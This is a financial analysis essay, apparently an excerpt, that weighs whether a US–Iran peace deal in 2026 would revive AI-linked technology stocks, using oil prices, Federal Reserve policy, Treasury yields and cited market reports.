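The best evidence that the war could hurt technology stocks is what happened to markets when it began. Fortune (2026) reported that by late March, traders thought the Federal Reserve was more likely to raise rates than cut them by the end of the year, and that an index of the seven largest technology companies was more than 10 percent below its record. Stocks around the world lost $9 trillion that month, according to Zawya's *Iran war and AI boom drive wild ride on global markets*. If the war caused these losses, a quick end to it might reverse them.

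Global markets surged on reports of a ceasefire, according to Free Press Journal's *Global Markets Rally On US–Iran Ceasefire, But Jefferies Flags Fragile Outlook*. AI stocks also rebounded as hopes of a ceasefire grew and investors moved back into technology, according to Dayanand's *AI stocks rebound as oil and gold fall*. The S&P 500 rose in ten of the eleven weeks to 12 June, a run that began around the time of the April ceasefire.

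That long rally is hard to reconcile with the five-step argument, because Hormuz stayed closed and oil, inflation and long-term yields all rose during much of it. Investors may have been relieved that the war was no longer getting worse, or buying because of AI. The Philadelphia semiconductor index gained about 80 percent in the first half of the year, according to Martin's July column.

The June deal gives a cleaner test because the news came over a weekend, when most markets were closed. On Monday 15 June the main share index rose 5.1 percent in Tokyo and 5.6 percent in Seoul, while Brent fell $3.45 to $83.88 a barrel, according to *Deal on ending the Iran war sends stocks soaring* (Kurtenbach, 2026). S&P 500 futures rose only 1 percent. Japan and South Korea import nearly all their oil and had more to gain than the United States, where cheaper oil also cuts the profits of a large oil industry.

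The Nasdaq 100 rose 2.48 percent on 18 June, the day after the two presidents signed the memorandum. The Federal Reserve also finished a meeting on 17 June, so the deal may not explain the whole rise.

AI stocks soon gave up much of this gain. In late June the Nasdaq lost 2.2 percent in one day as attention turned from the war to the high prices of AI companies, according to thenote.app's *US AI stock sell-off shakes markets from Wall Street to Asia*. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which has fewer technology companies, held steady. Puri (2026), in *Why Are Nvidia, AMD, and Micron Stocks Falling?*, blamed both AI valuations and the Federal Reserve's signals about inflation. That article appeared on 24 June, when Brent crude settled about a dollar above its pre-war price.

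Investors were still worried about interest rates even though a peace agreement had been signed and oil was cheap. Two days later, the research firm Capital Economics suggested that the AI rally might be in its final stages, according to Fortune's *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (2026).

Technology stocks had also fallen before the deal, on 9 June, when oil slipped below $90 on hopes of an agreement. The fall was due to new doubts about AI, according to *Tech Stocks Sink As AI Doubts Return And Oil Slips Below $90* (Prior, 2026). Choe reported that the S&P 500 was down 1.7 percent at one point that day. Chipmakers had rebounded the day before, after a weekend in which Iran and Israel struck each other, though both had pledged by Monday morning to de-escalate, according to Fortune.

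| Date (2026) | War news | Brent, dollars a barrel | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Iran nearly closes Hormuz | 72.48 before the war, 112.19 on 20 March | Seven largest technology companies in a correction |
| 9 June | Hopes of a deal | Oil below 90 | AI stocks fall; S&P 500 down 1.7% during the day |
| 15 June | Deal announced | 83.88 | Tokyo +5.1%, Seoul +5.6% |
| 18 June | Day after the signing | – | Nasdaq 100 +2.48% |
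| Late June | Tankers moving again | 73.74 on 24 June | Nasdaq −2.2% in one day |
| Mid-July | Ceasefire has collapsed | Up more than 4% on 13 July | Chip stocks' worst week in over a year |
| 6 October | War continues | Above 100 at the start of the month | Nasdaq Composite at a record |
| 30 October to 20 November | No deal, but no larger US attack | From about 113 to 92.57 | Nasdaq Composite −11% |

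The moves in AI stocks in March, mid-June and mid-July fit the idea that war hurts them and peace helps them, but the July case is doubtful. The Irish Times' *Chipmaker rout delivers dose of reality in markets* (2026) attributed the July fall mainly to concerns that AI investment would not justify high share prices, with the renewed fighting adding to the pressure. Eastern Eye also reported both causes.

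The argument is harder to reconcile with what happened in October and November. AI stocks reached their record in October, while oil and yields were high, and had their biggest losses in November, after both had dropped.

Oil got cheaper in November, but there was no peace, and investors knew that one attack could send the price back up. A supporter of the argument could fairly reply that a signed agreement would remove that danger. But the June agreement was also signed, and AI stocks were falling again within a week.

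### Would peace make oil cheap again?

It did in June, when Brent crude fell almost 16 percent in less than two weeks, from $87.33 on the last trading day before the announcement to $73.74 on 24 June.

A second deal would probably move the oil price less. Brent was at about $91 on 4 December, so a return to the June price would take off about another $18. It had already fallen by $25 since 23 October without an agreement, nearly 60 percent of the drop from October's high to the June price. AI stocks had not benefited, and the Nasdaq Composite was about 5 percent lower on 4 December than on 30 October.

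Part of the benefit of peace may already be in the oil price. Suppose traders think Brent would fall to $74 if peace lasted and return to $115 if the war got worse. A price of $91 then implies a probability *p* of lasting peace of

$$p = \frac{115-91}{115-74} \approx 59\%$$

The real range of outcomes is wider, and forecasts of a glut also hold the price down. But if traders already think peace is fairly likely, it can't surprise them much.

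Traders also have reason to doubt that a signed deal would last. The June deal lasted only three weeks, and the investment bank Jefferies had warned during the earlier ceasefire rally that the truce might be unstable, Free Press Journal reported. After a second deal, traders might wait for several quiet weeks in the strait before trading on the assumption that it would hold.

Repairs and shipping would also take time. According to Kurtenbach, energy experts said in June that oil prices might take months to stabilize, because shipping companies and insurers would want to be confident that the agreement would last. By December the Houthis had also claimed attacks on Saudi Arabia's largest refinery, and an agreement between Washington and Tehran might not stop further attacks. The US government may also want to refill its emergency oil reserve, which would add to demand just as Gulf supplies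 recovered.

Crude oil could get cheaper before repairs are finished, because the price of a futures contract depends on how much oil buyers expect to be available later. In June the price fell long before shipping was back to normal. But diesel could stay expensive for months after crude became cheap, because a damaged refinery produces nothing until someone repairs it.

### Would cheaper oil stop the Federal Reserve?

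Cheaper oil would lower inflation only modestly. A fall of $18 a barrel equals about 42 cents a gallon, or 11 percent of the November price of gasoline. Gasoline now makes up about 4 percent of the consumer price index, so if drivers got the whole saving, consumer prices would be about 0.4 percent lower than otherwise. September's inflation rate would have been 3.3 percent instead of 3.7 percent, still well above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target.

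Cheaper gasoline can lower consumer prices quickly, as it did in June, when they fell 0.4 percent. Cheaper diesel and jet fuel would reduce other prices later.

The Federal Reserve's problem is inflation that oil prices do not explain. Inflation was above target long before the war, and in October most officials feared that it could persist even if gasoline kept getting cheaper.

Brent fell by almost a fifth between 30 October and 18 November, yet the probability of a December rate increase rose from about 71 to 95 percent. Strong jobs and inflation figures mattered more to traders than the price of oil.

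Peace could give the Federal Reserve a reason to stop raising rates after December, even if it came too late to change the decision on 9 December. The Fed did not raise rates before the war, even though inflation was already above its goal, and peace might take it back to that position. Peace would also make another jump in energy prices less likely, and officials such as Neel Kashkari wanted higher rates partly because of repeated supply shocks.

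But cheaper gasoline leaves people with more money to spend on other things, which makes it slightly harder for the Federal Reserve to slow demand. A rise in share prices would add to the effect, because people who feel richer tend to spend more.

A peace deal could change the Bank of England's plans for interest rates more than the Federal Reserve's. Britain buys much of its energy abroad, so expensive energy makes the country as a whole poorer, while the United States exports oil and fuel. British interest rates have little influence on Nvidia's share price, though lower British yields would make US bonds somewhat more attractive to foreign investors.

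### How much would lower yields help AI stocks?

Long-term yields might not fall much either. The ten-year Treasury yield was 4.94 percent on 30 October and 4.93 percent on 20 November, even though Brent fell 18 percent in between. Strong economic data pushed the yield up, then investors leaving AI stocks pushed it back down. Government deficits and AI companies' borrowing would also continue after the war.

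The ten-year yield rose by 51 basis points between the eve of the war and late May. If peace reversed all of that rise, which is a generous assumption, and US shares have a duration of about 20 years, their prices would rise by about 10 percent. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,186.78 on 4 December and would have to rise 14.1 percent to reach its October record.

| Fall in the ten-year yield | Gain in share prices | Nasdaq Composite afterwards | Share of the gap to the record closed |
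|---|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | 2% | about 24,670 | 14% |
| 25 basis points | 5% | about 25,400 | 35% |
| 51 basis points (the whole spring rise) | 10.2% | about 26,650 | 72% |

These are closer to upper limits than forecasts, because a fall in yields that came from lower expected inflation would help shareholders much less.

Investors cared about rates in November. On 11 November, after October inflation exceeded forecasts, Euronews' *Markets fluctuate as US rate worries temper tech bounce* (2026) linked the weaker recovery in technology stocks to worries about US interest rates. A peace deal that calmed those worries could have helped technology stocks on such a day, although the Composite held up despite that week's jump in yields.

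Lower interest rates would help neoclouds, but not nearly enough. If the rate on all of CoreWeave's debt fell by half a percentage point, the company would eventually save about $235 million a year, just over 25% of its interest bill for the third quarter alone. Lenders would still charge it extra interest because of their doubts about the company.

The same arithmetic applies to the whole industry. A Brookings Institution paper projects spending of $10 trillion on data centers, power, chips and computer equipment between 2025 and 2032, according to The Week's *The AI bubble* (2026). If investors want an 8 percent return, that spending has to earn $800 billion a year after the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If peace lowers interest rates and investors accept 7.5 percent, it has to earn $750 billion. That target is about 6 percent lower, which matters little if customers are willing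 to pay only half as much.

The Week describes a shortage of profits as the main concern about the AI boom. The other suspected causes of the November sell-off also have little to do with Iran. A ceasefire would not affect building permits for American data centers or whether Nvidia keeps financing its customers. On 4 December AI stocks fell sharply over worries about OpenAI's revenue, although Brent crude was cheaper than at the start of the week.

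Peace would help some AI projects directly. Iran had threatened to attack data centers in the Gulf, and an agreement would make those sites safer and cheaper to insure. This could matter a lot to the companies building there, but the share prices of Nvidia and its suppliers depend mostly on data centers in the United States.

The strongest argument for a rescue is that good news about the war can reduce, within minutes, the premium that frightened investors want for holding shares, even if interest rates don't change. This explains why stocks jumped on 15 June, long before cheaper oil could have affected inflation. A rally could also help companies sell new shares, and a neocloud that raises money this way keeps it after the rally ends. But such a rescue depends on investors' mood, and fear about AI returned quickly after the June deal.

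### Rescuing the broad market or rescuing AI stocks

The rest of the stock market has more to gain from peace. Airlines and delivery companies buy a lot of fuel, and shops sell more when their customers spend less on gasoline. Homebuilders would benefit if mortgage rates fell.

AI stocks can also fall while most of the market rallies, as they did when oil plunged on 4 November. That day is a poor test of how oil prices affect AI stocks, because investors were also reacting to the election results.

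If peace raised profits at airlines, banks and retailers, investors might even sell AI stocks to buy shares in those companies. AI stocks had been attractive in October partly because little else was doing well.

A fall in AI stocks would still weigh on the broad market, because AI-linked companies make up about 30 percent of US stocks by value, according to The Week. If they fell another 10 percent, the whole market would lose 3 percent, and other stocks would have to rise about 4.3 percent to offset that. They could plausibly rise that much in a peace rally. If AI stocks fell another 30 percent, the rest would have to rise almost 13 percent.
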